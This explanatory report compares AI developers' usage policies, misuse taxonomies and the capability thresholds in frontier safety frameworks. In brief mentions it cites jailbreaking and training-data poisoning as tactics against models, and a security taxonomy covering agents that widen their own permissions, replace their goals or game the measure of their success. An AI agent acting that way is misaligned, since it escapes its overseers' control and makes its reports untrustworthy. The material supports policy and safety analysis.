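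Usage policies also cover people who mean no harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict automated decisions made without human review in areas such as housing, employment and medicine. An employer who breaks such a rule may be careless rather than malicious, so the number of policy violations does not measure the number of malicious users.

### A network scan under three policies

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to scan a company's network and list its weaknesses. The same request, word for word, could come from a consultant the company hired, a stranger who plans to report any flaws to the company, or a thief looking for a way in.

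The consultant breaks none of the three policies. Anthropic explicitly permits security testing with the system owner's authorisation. OpenAI and Google don't mention authorisation, but a scan that the owner ordered is hard to describe as an attack on the owner. The consultant may still have trouble using Claude for the work, because Anthropic's automatic safeguards can block permitted requests. Anthropic says that a block does not in itself mean that the user has broken the rules.

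The policies differ on whether a well-meaning stranger may scan someone else's network for flaws. Anthropic forbids people to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" without the owner's authorisation, so the scan breaks its rules even if the stranger means well and never enters the network. The exceptions are scans that fall within a published disclosure policy or an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

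OpenAI forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach" of someone else's system. A scan that finds a vulnerability without exploiting it may do none of these, although OpenAI could decide that it was "abusive cyber activity". OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" without saying whose systems it means. The rule probably refers to tests of OpenAI's models, because the next item on the list concerns getting around OpenAI's own safeguards.

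The stranger has the best case under Google's policy, which prohibits abusing, harming, interfering with or disrupting other people's infrastructure. A quiet scan might do none of those things, and Google also allows exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. However, if the scan is illegal where the stranger lives, it breaks all three companies' general rules against unlawful activity.

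The thief breaks all three policies but has a strong reason to pose as the consultant. Anthropic's wording has a practical advantage here because a developer can ask for evidence of authorisation, such as a contract with the company, whereas no document can prove good intentions.

### Exceptions for researchers

Security researchers and biologists often need help with tasks that would be alarming if someone else asked for them. Anthropic lets them apply to its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved users access with adjusted safeguards.

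These programmes change what the safeguards block, but they don't necessarily change the rules. Anthropic's section on hacking includes an exception for authorised research, but its section on weapons doesn't. The weapons section forbids modifying or testing biological agents to adjust their resistance to medical countermeasures. Read literally, this could cover a scientist checking whether a vaccine still works against a new variant. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend that, but the scientist has to rely on the terms of the programme or on the company's good sense.

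OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. Google allows exceptions for educational, scientific, documentary and artistic work, among other purposes. A student without institutional backing could qualify under Google's approach, but couldn't know in advance whether Google would agree.

Developers were slow to accommodate independent research on their own models. Klyman cites an earlier finding that none of seven major developers offered a comprehensive exemption for researchers. He also cites an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work. Davidson and colleagues note that some developers' terms could also conflict with research outside security, since psychologists often deceive participants in experiments and social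 scientists infer emotions from text. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. This would give researchers more certainty than a promise of case-by-case review, although developers would still have to check who was a genuine researcher.

### Military and government customers

Developers have changed their position on military use more than on almost anything else in their policies. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a line that prohibited using its models for "military and warfare", reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier, according to Klyman. In its changelog, OpenAI says only that it updated the policies that month to make them clearer and provide more service-specific guidance.

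OpenAI now allows national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved. Its customers must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Its general ban on developing weapons still covers conventional weapons, but OpenAI can grant exceptions to certain restrictions, and it doesn't say which restrictions allow no exceptions.

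Meta changed its position in November 2024 and offered Llama to US agencies and contractors for national security work. TechRadar reported that its partners included Lockheed Martin and Oracle, and that Llama's acceptable use policy prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In one of Meta's more modest examples, Oracle was using the model to summarise aircraft maintenance documents to help technicians diagnose problems faster. Meta still invites government agencies and their partners to ask about uses that its policy forbids.

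Anthropic's public rules on weapons have become more specific. ConductAtlas (2026) preserves an earlier version that prohibited, among other things, designing "weaponization and delivery processes". The November 2026 text adds targeting, fire control and putting weapons on drones, and its section on surveillance forbids battlefield management. But Anthropic says it may adapt these restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to fit their public mission and legal authority, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

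These terms also matter to the government. In a record dated February 27, 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) warned that federal procurement officers might face restrictions or closer scrutiny when buying Anthropic's products for military and federal supply chains.

All three companies therefore publicly forbid some military uses that they can still permit privately. This may be reasonable, since an army has legal duties that an anonymous customer doesn't. But outsiders can't tell from the published list what a government may do with a model, because that depends on the government's contract.

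### Enforcement and responsibility

Klyman found little public information on how developers enforced their policies in 2024. Of the 14 developers that had supplied information for a set of transparency reports, ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they explained their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy.

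Google has since described its procedure in more detail on a help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, notifies people who break the rules, restricts repeat offenders and hears appeals. The page gives no figures on how often any of this happens.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined how these terms divide responsibility between the company and the user. It covered the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. Two of the team's four annotators answered 59 questions about each service, and one of the four, who had worked with legal terms, helped each pair settle disagreements. All six sets of terms made users responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules, without giving them information about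 how the model worked or control over it. Users could lose their accounts if the outputs broke those rules.

Content rules are especially awkward in this respect because a model can produce forbidden material that the user never asked for. Klyman makes the related objection that it may be fair to hold someone responsible for maliciously spreading self-harm content, but not for turning to a chatbot because they are in danger of hurting themselves.

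### Rules for downloadable models

A company that runs its own service can watch for violations and close accounts. But Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that once someone has downloaded Llama, it has no access to their inputs or outputs unless they share them. One of Meta's examples of a forbidden use is an electric company running a city's power grid with Llama, but Meta has no technical means of finding out whether the company complies.

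Many downloadable models come with no usage rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded such models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, and found a licence for 85% of them but an acceptable use policy for only 21.2%. The second figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither their model cards nor their licences refer to Alibaba's usage policy. Including them would raise the share to about 40%, though someone who downloads a Qwen model could easily never learn of the policy.

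A model's licence can also undermine a list of forbidden uses. More than 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant broad rights to use, change and share the material. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences are legally incompatible with such a list and will often override it. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure that users notice them.

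Writing the restrictions into a custom licence, as Meta did for Llama, avoids the conflict between the two documents, but the licence may not be enforceable. Such licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Klyman also reports an argument that developers can't sue people who receive a model from someone else who downloaded it.

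Even so, Klyman expects most private companies to follow the rules, because their lawyers will want to avoid the risk, and most individuals have no interest in doing what the rules forbid. A policy for a downloadable model may therefore influence careful businesses but do little to stop criminals.

Meta released a newer model, Muse Glimmer, under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence on August 10, 2026, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. If Chae and colleagues are right about such licences, Meta thereby gave up most of its legal power to forbid particular uses of the model.

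## Choosing how to organise a misuse taxonomy

A misuse taxonomy is an organised set of categories for sorting harmful uses. A developer needs one to count violations of its usage policy, write tests or compare misuse from year to year. Overlap between categories changes the counts, because the same case can fit more than one. Overlap does little harm in a usage policy, where a fraudster who breaks two rules loses the account either way.

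There are four main ways to sort misuse. Grouping cases by the harm to the victim suits usage rules and tests of what a model refuses. Grouping them by the attacker's tactic, such as faking a voice, shows engineers which features people abuse. Investigators need cases grouped by actor and motive to judge who might return and what would deter them. Grouping cases by the stage of an attack shows defenders where they could have interrupted it.

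### Sorting by harm

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests across twelve hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", so a company can skip them if they pose no hazard in its product.

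MLCommons defines acceptable and unacceptable responses for each category. For most crimes, a chatbot may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. MLCommons grades systems from Poor to Excellent using 12,000 confidential test prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and others imitate one who offers a cover story, such as being a safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker, who would get many more harmful answers.

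The scheme classifies what a chatbot writes. Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm, so a good grade on nonviolent crimes doesn't show how many people a model would help to defraud. Version 1.0 also covers only text exchanges consisting of one prompt and one reply.

AIR 2024 is a much finer scheme, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories at its four levels. The top level consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built the scheme from eight government policies in the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers. They read every line, extracted each risk that a document named, and grouped similar risks from the bottom up.

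AIR 2024's count of 314 categories exaggerates how many different harms it contains. It combines every type of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, which produces 72 categories. Combining discriminatory activities with protected characteristics produces another 60. The taxonomy is therefore most detailed where policies contain long lists, which isn't necessarily where misuse is most common or most severe. It also leaves out safety frameworks, because it was designed to compare what companies legally prohibit.

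Basing categories on existing rules makes gaps between the rules easy to find. In 2024, none of the company policies covered harm to workers' rights and job quality, although a US executive order did. But the categories become outdated as the rules change. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their usage policies. The categories also reflect the aims of whoever wrote the rules. Some in Zeng, Klyman and colleagues' taxonomy, such as subverting state power, come from Chinese requirements that they themselves describe as amounting to censorship.

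### Sorting by tactic and motive

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from reported incidents instead. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google's Jigsaw unit and Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used manual searches and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and had 191 cases after removing duplicates and irrelevant reports. Two authors reviewed each report independently, revised the categories as patterns emerged, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

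The taxonomy's main division is between exploiting what a model can do and compromising the model itself. It lists ten tactics of exploitation, including *impersonation*, in which someone uses AI to act as a real person in real time; *sockpuppeting*, which involves an invented person; and *appropriated likeness*, which involves a static depiction of a real person. Tactics for compromising a model include jailbreaking (getting around its restrictions) and poisoning its training data.

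Nearly nine in ten of the reported cases involved exploiting the models' capabilities. Almost all attacks on the models themselves were research demonstrations. The team found only two real-world examples: a tool that artists use to spoil their work as training data, and a chatbot without content restrictions. Most of the misuse needed little technical skill.

Impersonation was the most common tactic, accounting for 55 (about 22%) of the 249 uses that the team tabulates by goal. Scaling and amplification, which means using AI to produce or spread material in bulk, was second with 34, followed by sockpuppeting (31) and falsification (29), such as fake images of an explosion at the Pentagon.

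The most common goals were manipulating opinion (27%), making money from products or services (21%), and scams and fraud (18%). Research accounted for 15%, harassment for 6% and reaching a larger audience for 4%. These percentages are shares of the 249 tactic uses, although Marchal and colleagues describe them as shares of reported cases. A campaign that combined three tactics therefore counts three times, which gives elaborate campaigns more weight than simple ones.

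The figures also include a lot of conduct that isn't malicious. Marchal and colleagues classify opinion manipulation and profit-making, which together make up 47% of the total, as "not inherently adversarial". These cases include political candidates who used AI to improve their image and small companies that mass-produced low-quality articles. Some of this broke no terms of service. But the profit-making group also includes people who sold sexual deepfakes of celebrities, so a drafter can't assume the whole group is harmless or judge harm by motive alone.

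Motives are also hard to establish. Marchal and colleagues call their judgements educated guesses based on the reporting, and they assigned only one main goal to each case. They recorded who was responsible only where a report made it clear. Any scheme based on actors has to deal with such gaps, because criminals usually hide their identities.

Media reports are useful for discovering new kinds of misuse, but they are weak evidence of how common each kind is. Journalists favour sensational stories, and a fake recording of a politician is easier to notice than malicious code disguised with AI. Companies may also keep attacks private. Only three of the 249 tactic uses served cyberattacks, which probably reflects news coverage more than the actual frequency of such attacks. The cases also end in March 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Marchal and colleagues call for better sources of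 anonymised data, similar to the aviation industry's system for sharing safety information.

### Sorting by stage

Security teams often describe cyberattacks using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its top-level categories, called *tactics*, are the aims an attacker pursues at different points in an attack, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. The methods for achieving these aims are called *techniques*, and many have more specific sub-techniques. Marchal and colleagues use "tactics" to mean something closer to MITRE's techniques.

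According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of its catalogue, released on October 13, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' computer systems. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate sets. The catalogue also covers 182 attacker groups, 61 campaigns and hundreds of detection strategies. A defender who recognises a technique can therefore look up who has used it and how to detect it.

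Sorting misuse by stage of attack helps a developer distinguish a user who is gathering information about a target from one who is already inside its network. However, the stage doesn't indicate how serious the outcome will be, since the same kind of break-in could expose trivial information or shut down a water utility. ATT&CK is also limited to attacks on computer systems, so it is little help in sorting harassment or sexual images.

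Fraud also fitted poorly. Sundar (2025), in *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense*, noted that nobody had produced a comprehensive catalogue of fraud techniques comparable to ATT&CK. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense filled that gap in April 2026 with the Fight Fraud Framework, or F3. It developed F3 with banks, retailers and security companies (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *Fraud Fighters Unite with MITRE F3*, 2026). Two of F3's seven stages do not appear in ATT&CK, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*: positioning, in which a fraudster who has gained access collects data or prepares the theft, and monetization, in which the fraudster turns stolen assets into usable money.

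### New categories for AI agents

The rise of AI agents has prompted several revisions to ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of threats involving AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a release with 66 techniques, including new agent-focused ones developed with the security company Zenity. By November 2025 there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE now records how strong the evidence for each technique is, on a scale that starts with "feasible" for those that have worked in a research or academic setting. That label would have been useful for the cases Marchal and colleagues collected, in which nearly all attacks on models were demonstrations.

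The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) applied ATLAS to incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified techniques that attackers depended on and that defenders might therefore block. Version 20 of ATT&CK also added techniques that involve AI.

Other new categories mix misuse with malfunction. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduces a category called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that widen their own permissions, replace their goals or game the measure of their success. An agent could do any of these without a malicious user. HackerOne's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* reports that its testers can now classify findings under a 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. HackerOne's examples of agent-specific risks include both abuse of an agent's tools and autonomy failures. These lists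 are useful for securing a product, but a developer using them to count misuse would first have to separate it from malfunction.

Unlike its list of hazards, MLCommons' draft for agents (MLCommons, 2026) arranges principles by level of maturity. For instance, an agent might work well under usual circumstances but not yet have been shown to resist attackers.

### One scam under four schemes

One case that Marchal and colleagues collected shows how much the choice of scheme matters. Scammers used generative AI to imitate the faces and voices of several of a finance worker's coworkers on a video call. The worker believed the call was real and transferred $25 million.

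| Scheme | Category for the scam | Other cases in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, by harm | Nonviolent crimes | Hacking, theft and drug crimes |
| AIR 2024, by harm | Fraudulent schemes, misrepresentation or other unlawful activities | Depends on the coder's choice |
| Marchal and colleagues, by tactic | Impersonation | Fake recordings of politicians |
| Marchal and colleagues, by motive | Scam and fraud | Romance scams and forged identity documents |
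| ATT&CK, by stage | Impersonation, then financial theft, plus any earlier research on the victims | Email fraud with or without AI |

Voice scams fit easily into AILuminate's category, but the category is so broad that a fall in requests about drugs could hide a rise in these scams. The benchmark's prompts would test only whether a chatbot helps with the text of a scam, not whether an audio model will copy a colleague's voice.

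Under AIR 2024, the coder's choice of category affects which companies appear to forbid the scam. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues list only DeepSeek and Baidu as covering "fraudulent schemes", although they also describe fraud-related rules in OpenAI's policies. A reader who checked only that category would wrongly conclude that most developers had ignored fraud.

Sorting by tactic is the most useful approach for a company that sells voice software, because the same safeguard might stop both a scam and a fake recording of a politician. In the data from Marchal and colleagues, impersonation appeared 22 times in scams and 20 times in attempts to manipulate opinion. A team that looked only at fraud would miss more than half of the impersonation cases.

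An analyst using ATT&CK would record several steps instead of one crime. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) places impersonation under the tactic of stealth, so a count of stealth techniques would include both this video call and methods for hiding malicious software. ATLAS has a closer match in MITRE's *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing*, which covers cloned voices in phone calls and copied faces in video meetings. MITRE's *Generate Deepfakes* covers creating the deepfakes beforehand.

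None of these categories reflects the size of the loss. A $25 million theft and a failed attempt to steal $500 would each count as one scam, so a developer has to record severity separately.

### What makes a taxonomy reliable

A good taxonomy has a stated purpose, definitions that different people apply in the same way, categories narrow enough to test, and a way to handle cases that don't fit. A drafter can check most of this by having two people independently sort the same sample of cases.

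The first problem to look for is overlap, which shows up when a case fits two categories or the totals exceed the number of cases. In AILuminate, a prompt about defamation can lead to a response that helps with fraud, but the scoring assigns any violation to the prompt's category, so the defamation grade gets worse even though the response contains no defamation. Multiple labels are fine if the publisher states what it is counting. If each case needs a single label, the definitions should include a rule for cases that fit more than one category. Marchal and colleagues, for example, put child sexual abuse material in its own category even when someone had made it using another tactic on their list.

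Disagreement between coders is harder for readers to see, because teams often publish only the labels they finally agreed on. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. A low value suggests that the definitions are unclear or the cases lack the necessary information. Marchal and colleagues resolved disagreements by discussion but did not report how often they had disagreed, so readers can't tell which categories were difficult.

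*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned AIR 2024 into a benchmark with separate grading instructions for each category. Its AI grader reached a kappa of 0.86 with human graders, compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used the same instructions for every category. The human graders were five of the study's own authors, and they judged whether a model had refused rather than which category a case belonged to. Even so, the result suggests that writing a detailed definition for each category may help.

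A category is too broad to test when results vary widely within it. AIR 2024 puts targeted phishing and network intrusion in the same third-level category, confidentiality. In the 2024 tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request about network intrusion but only half of those about targeted phishing, so a combined refusal rate of about 75% would not accurately describe its results for either.

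Very narrow categories cause a different problem, because each may have too few prompts to give a stable score. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts for 314 categories, or about 18 each, so one changed answer can move a category's score by more than five percentage points. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per category, which makes its scores steadier, but its categories are much vaguer. A drafter can get both advantages by collecting results in narrow categories and publishing scores only where there are enough cases.

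Harms with no category can go unnoticed the longest because nobody counts them. Comparing taxonomies is one way to find them. Zeng, Yang and colleagues checked three earlier benchmarks against AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories and found that they covered 26%, 51% and 71% of them. None of the three covered non-consensual nudity, which later became a major problem with Grok. A growing "other" category also suggests that categories are missing, but an empty one is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because coders can force new behaviour into old categories. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched every action they recorded to ATT&CK, even though the version they used had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself.

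Fixing any of these problems makes it harder to compare new figures with old ones. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's large "defense evasion" tactic into stealth, which covers hiding from security tools, and defense impairment, which covers disabling them (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). But some techniques belong to both, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how customers can update detection rules that relied on the old tactic. A developer that revises its taxonomy should publish a table linking old categories to new ones, because readers may otherwise mistake a change in definitions for a change in crime.

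A developer can combine schemes by giving each incident separate labels for harm, tactic, motive and stage, and leaving a label blank where the evidence is missing. Harm is the most practical main heading, because usage policies and safety frameworks already use it. Tactic is a sensible second label, because investigators can often see what someone asked a model to do long before they know the person's identity or motive.

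## Turning a harm into a capability threshold

A safety framework needs capability thresholds to specify how capable a model must be before a severe harm becomes realistic, because a taxonomy only sorts harmful uses. Most thresholds are a sentence or two long, and their wording determines which models need stronger protection.

### From a harm to a threshold

Google sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities a model would need. For any harm, a drafter has to name an actor, the actor's route to it, and the obstacle now in the way. The threshold is the ability that would remove the obstacle, and the framework links that threshold to a form of protection.

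Suppose the harm is a wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals. The actor is a criminal gang, and its route is to break into each hospital's network, lock the computers and demand payment. The gang already knows how to do this, so a model that explained ransomware would add little. But it has only a few skilled members, and each attack takes them weeks, so the capability to worry about is automating the attacks.

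Similarly, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A criminal group could gain access to such a model by opening an account or stealing it, so OpenAI requires both safeguards against misuse and security controls.

A drafter who picks the wrong obstacle will set the wrong threshold. If the gang's main difficulty were collecting ransoms without the police tracing the money, a model could automate every break-in and the gang might earn little more. Many harms also have several obstacles, such as skill, money and materials, and removing one may make little difference while the others remain.

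### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The first covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

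The novel-weapons threshold concerns a much more capable actor. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. To create a new kind of weapon, this team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for that expertise, so the team could complete the whole process from design to use.

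In footnotes, Anthropic suggests judging what the team could do otherwise by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It also specifies that the weapon must have the potential to cause events at least comparable to COVID-19.

Some of these words describe things that researchers can measure, at least roughly, while others depend on judgement.

| Wording | What researchers could measure | What needs judgement |
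|---|---|---|
| Known weapons: "basic technical backgrounds" | Participants' degrees and experience | Whether the participants resemble real attackers |
| Known weapons: "significantly help" | The difference in performance with and without the model | How big a difference is significant, and what the people without the model may use |
| Known weapons: "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Very little | Both the size of the damage and its likelihood |
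| Novel weapons: "well-resourced team" | Budget and qualifications | Which teams real attackers could assemble |
| Novel weapons: "functionally substitute" | How the model compares with specialists on selected tasks | Whether those tasks capture everything a specialist contributes |
| Novel weapons: "small number" of specialists | A rough count of people with the skill | Who belongs in the count |
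| Novel weapons: AI models of 2023 | Performance with an old model on the same tasks | Very little, if the old model is still available |
| Novel weapons: comparable to COVID-19 | The damage from the real pandemic | The damage from a weapon that nobody has built |

The measurable words in the two thresholds mostly describe the people and the baseline. Whether a model has crossed either threshold depends more on how analysts interpret "significantly", "substitute" and "potential", so two careful analysts could read the same test results and disagree. Nobody can responsibly test the whole process from design to use, so developers have to test parts of it and infer the rest.

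Anthropic's 2023 baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but it applies only to the novel-weapons threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic doesn't specify what a model's help should be compared with. The choice could change the result, because a model might help a novice significantly more than a search engine does but no more than the previous year's chatbots.

The novel-weapons threshold is also based on the assumption that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier". If the main barrier were the supply of materials, a model could replace the specialist without bringing the team much closer to a weapon. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold to fit its threat model better.

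The two thresholds lead to different protections. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current safeguards and expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. It says this would probably require about level 4 on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

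For novel weapons, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry. It says it will extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, identify the most worrying threats, and share with policymakers ideas for detecting and responding to them. It doesn't say it expects to meet the recommended standard. If a model crossed the more serious threshold, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would therefore increase much more than its own commitments.

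### How OpenAI and Google word their thresholds

OpenAI has two capability levels for each danger it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. Google has a single critical level for each kind of misuse.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Harm | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
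| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | "Novice" with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | More frequent attacks with known agents | Misuse safeguards before release, and High-standard security |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or a model working without human help | None in the threshold | Potentially millions of deaths | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
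| Google, CBRN | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Severe", no figure | A safety case before release, and recommended security level 2+ |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not named | "Existing bottlenecks" | Many more attacks of existing kinds | As for High in biology, plus protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | A model working without human help, or with only a broad goal | None in the threshold | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
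| Google, cyber | Not named | No generative AI | "Severe", no figure | As for CBRN |
| Google, manipulation | Not named | No generative AI | "Severe", no figure | As for CBRN |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a developer has reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Google's "level 2+" starts from the second level of RAND's scale and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

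OpenAI's High threshold defines the biological attacker by skill, while Google's threshold uses resources. An experienced biologist with no money could fall under Google's threshold, but OpenAI's concerns help for novices and so better fits a wealthy amateur. A drafter concerned about both people should specify both skill and money.

The choice of attacker also affects how much security a model needs. Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it from a well-protected company, so it doesn't recommend security against the strongest states. Anthropic recommends stronger security for novel weapons because the attackers it has in mind are more capable.

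Google sets its thresholds at "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 100 expected deaths a year. Google doesn't explain whether this model would meet the threshold because the attack would kill 100,000 people, or fall short because the expected harm is only 100 deaths a year.

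OpenAI's thresholds are more concrete, but they still leave a lot to interpretation. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met this threshold. The examples it published from expert-led tests involved a well-protected browser and operating system. The company still had to judge whether these showed an ability to break into "many" critical systems. It also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly looser.

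Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger resistance to misuse, stricter isolation during development, and monitoring whenever customers use the model with tools. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers before expanding access for defenders. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

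Developers also try to prepare before a model crosses a threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches one before the next full assessment. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as if each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The first model it treated as High came out in February 2026. This preparation makes a threshold's exact wording less important, because developers can start work on safeguards before they are certain a model has crossed it.

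### Absolute and marginal risk

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Absolute risk* is the total chance and size of a harm. *Marginal risk* is the part that one model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1% without AI and 3% once several companies offer equally capable and poorly protected models. The absolute risk is then 3%. If one company withdrew its model, attackers could switch to another, so the risk might fall only to 2.9%. Each company could truthfully claim that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points, even though the models together have tripled the risk.

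Capability thresholds also compare a model with other tools, and the biological thresholds mostly use fixed baselines, such as the tools of 2021. But when a developer decides whether to release a model, it may compare the model with competitors' current ones. A model can therefore offer far more help than the tools of 2021 but add little risk if a competitor's model offers the same help.

The case for considering marginal risk is strongest when people can freely download an equally capable model. Blocking biology questions would then inconvenience legitimate scientists, while a determined attacker could use the other model. But the argument is dangerous if every company relies on it, because no company would take responsibility for the total risk.

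Anthropic now requires its risk reports to assess, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by arguing that its model adds little risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

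Google includes marginal risk in its ordinary release decisions. Its reviewers may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release probably adds little risk. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if it matches how other developers protect similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks.

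### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements for a type of capability if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

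These conditions make it hard for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly. But the more reckless the competitor is, the easier it is to satisfy the condition about overall risk, because attackers already have a good alternative in the competitor's model. OpenAI's safeguards would also only have to be stronger than that competitor's, however weak those were. Google's framework does not similarly require the company to announce when a competitor's weaker safeguards have influenced a decision.

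Anthropic's policy once had a clause of this kind too. Williams and Freund describe how it changed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a malicious developer was heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version was broader and applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised in such cases to try seriously to persuade the US government to act.

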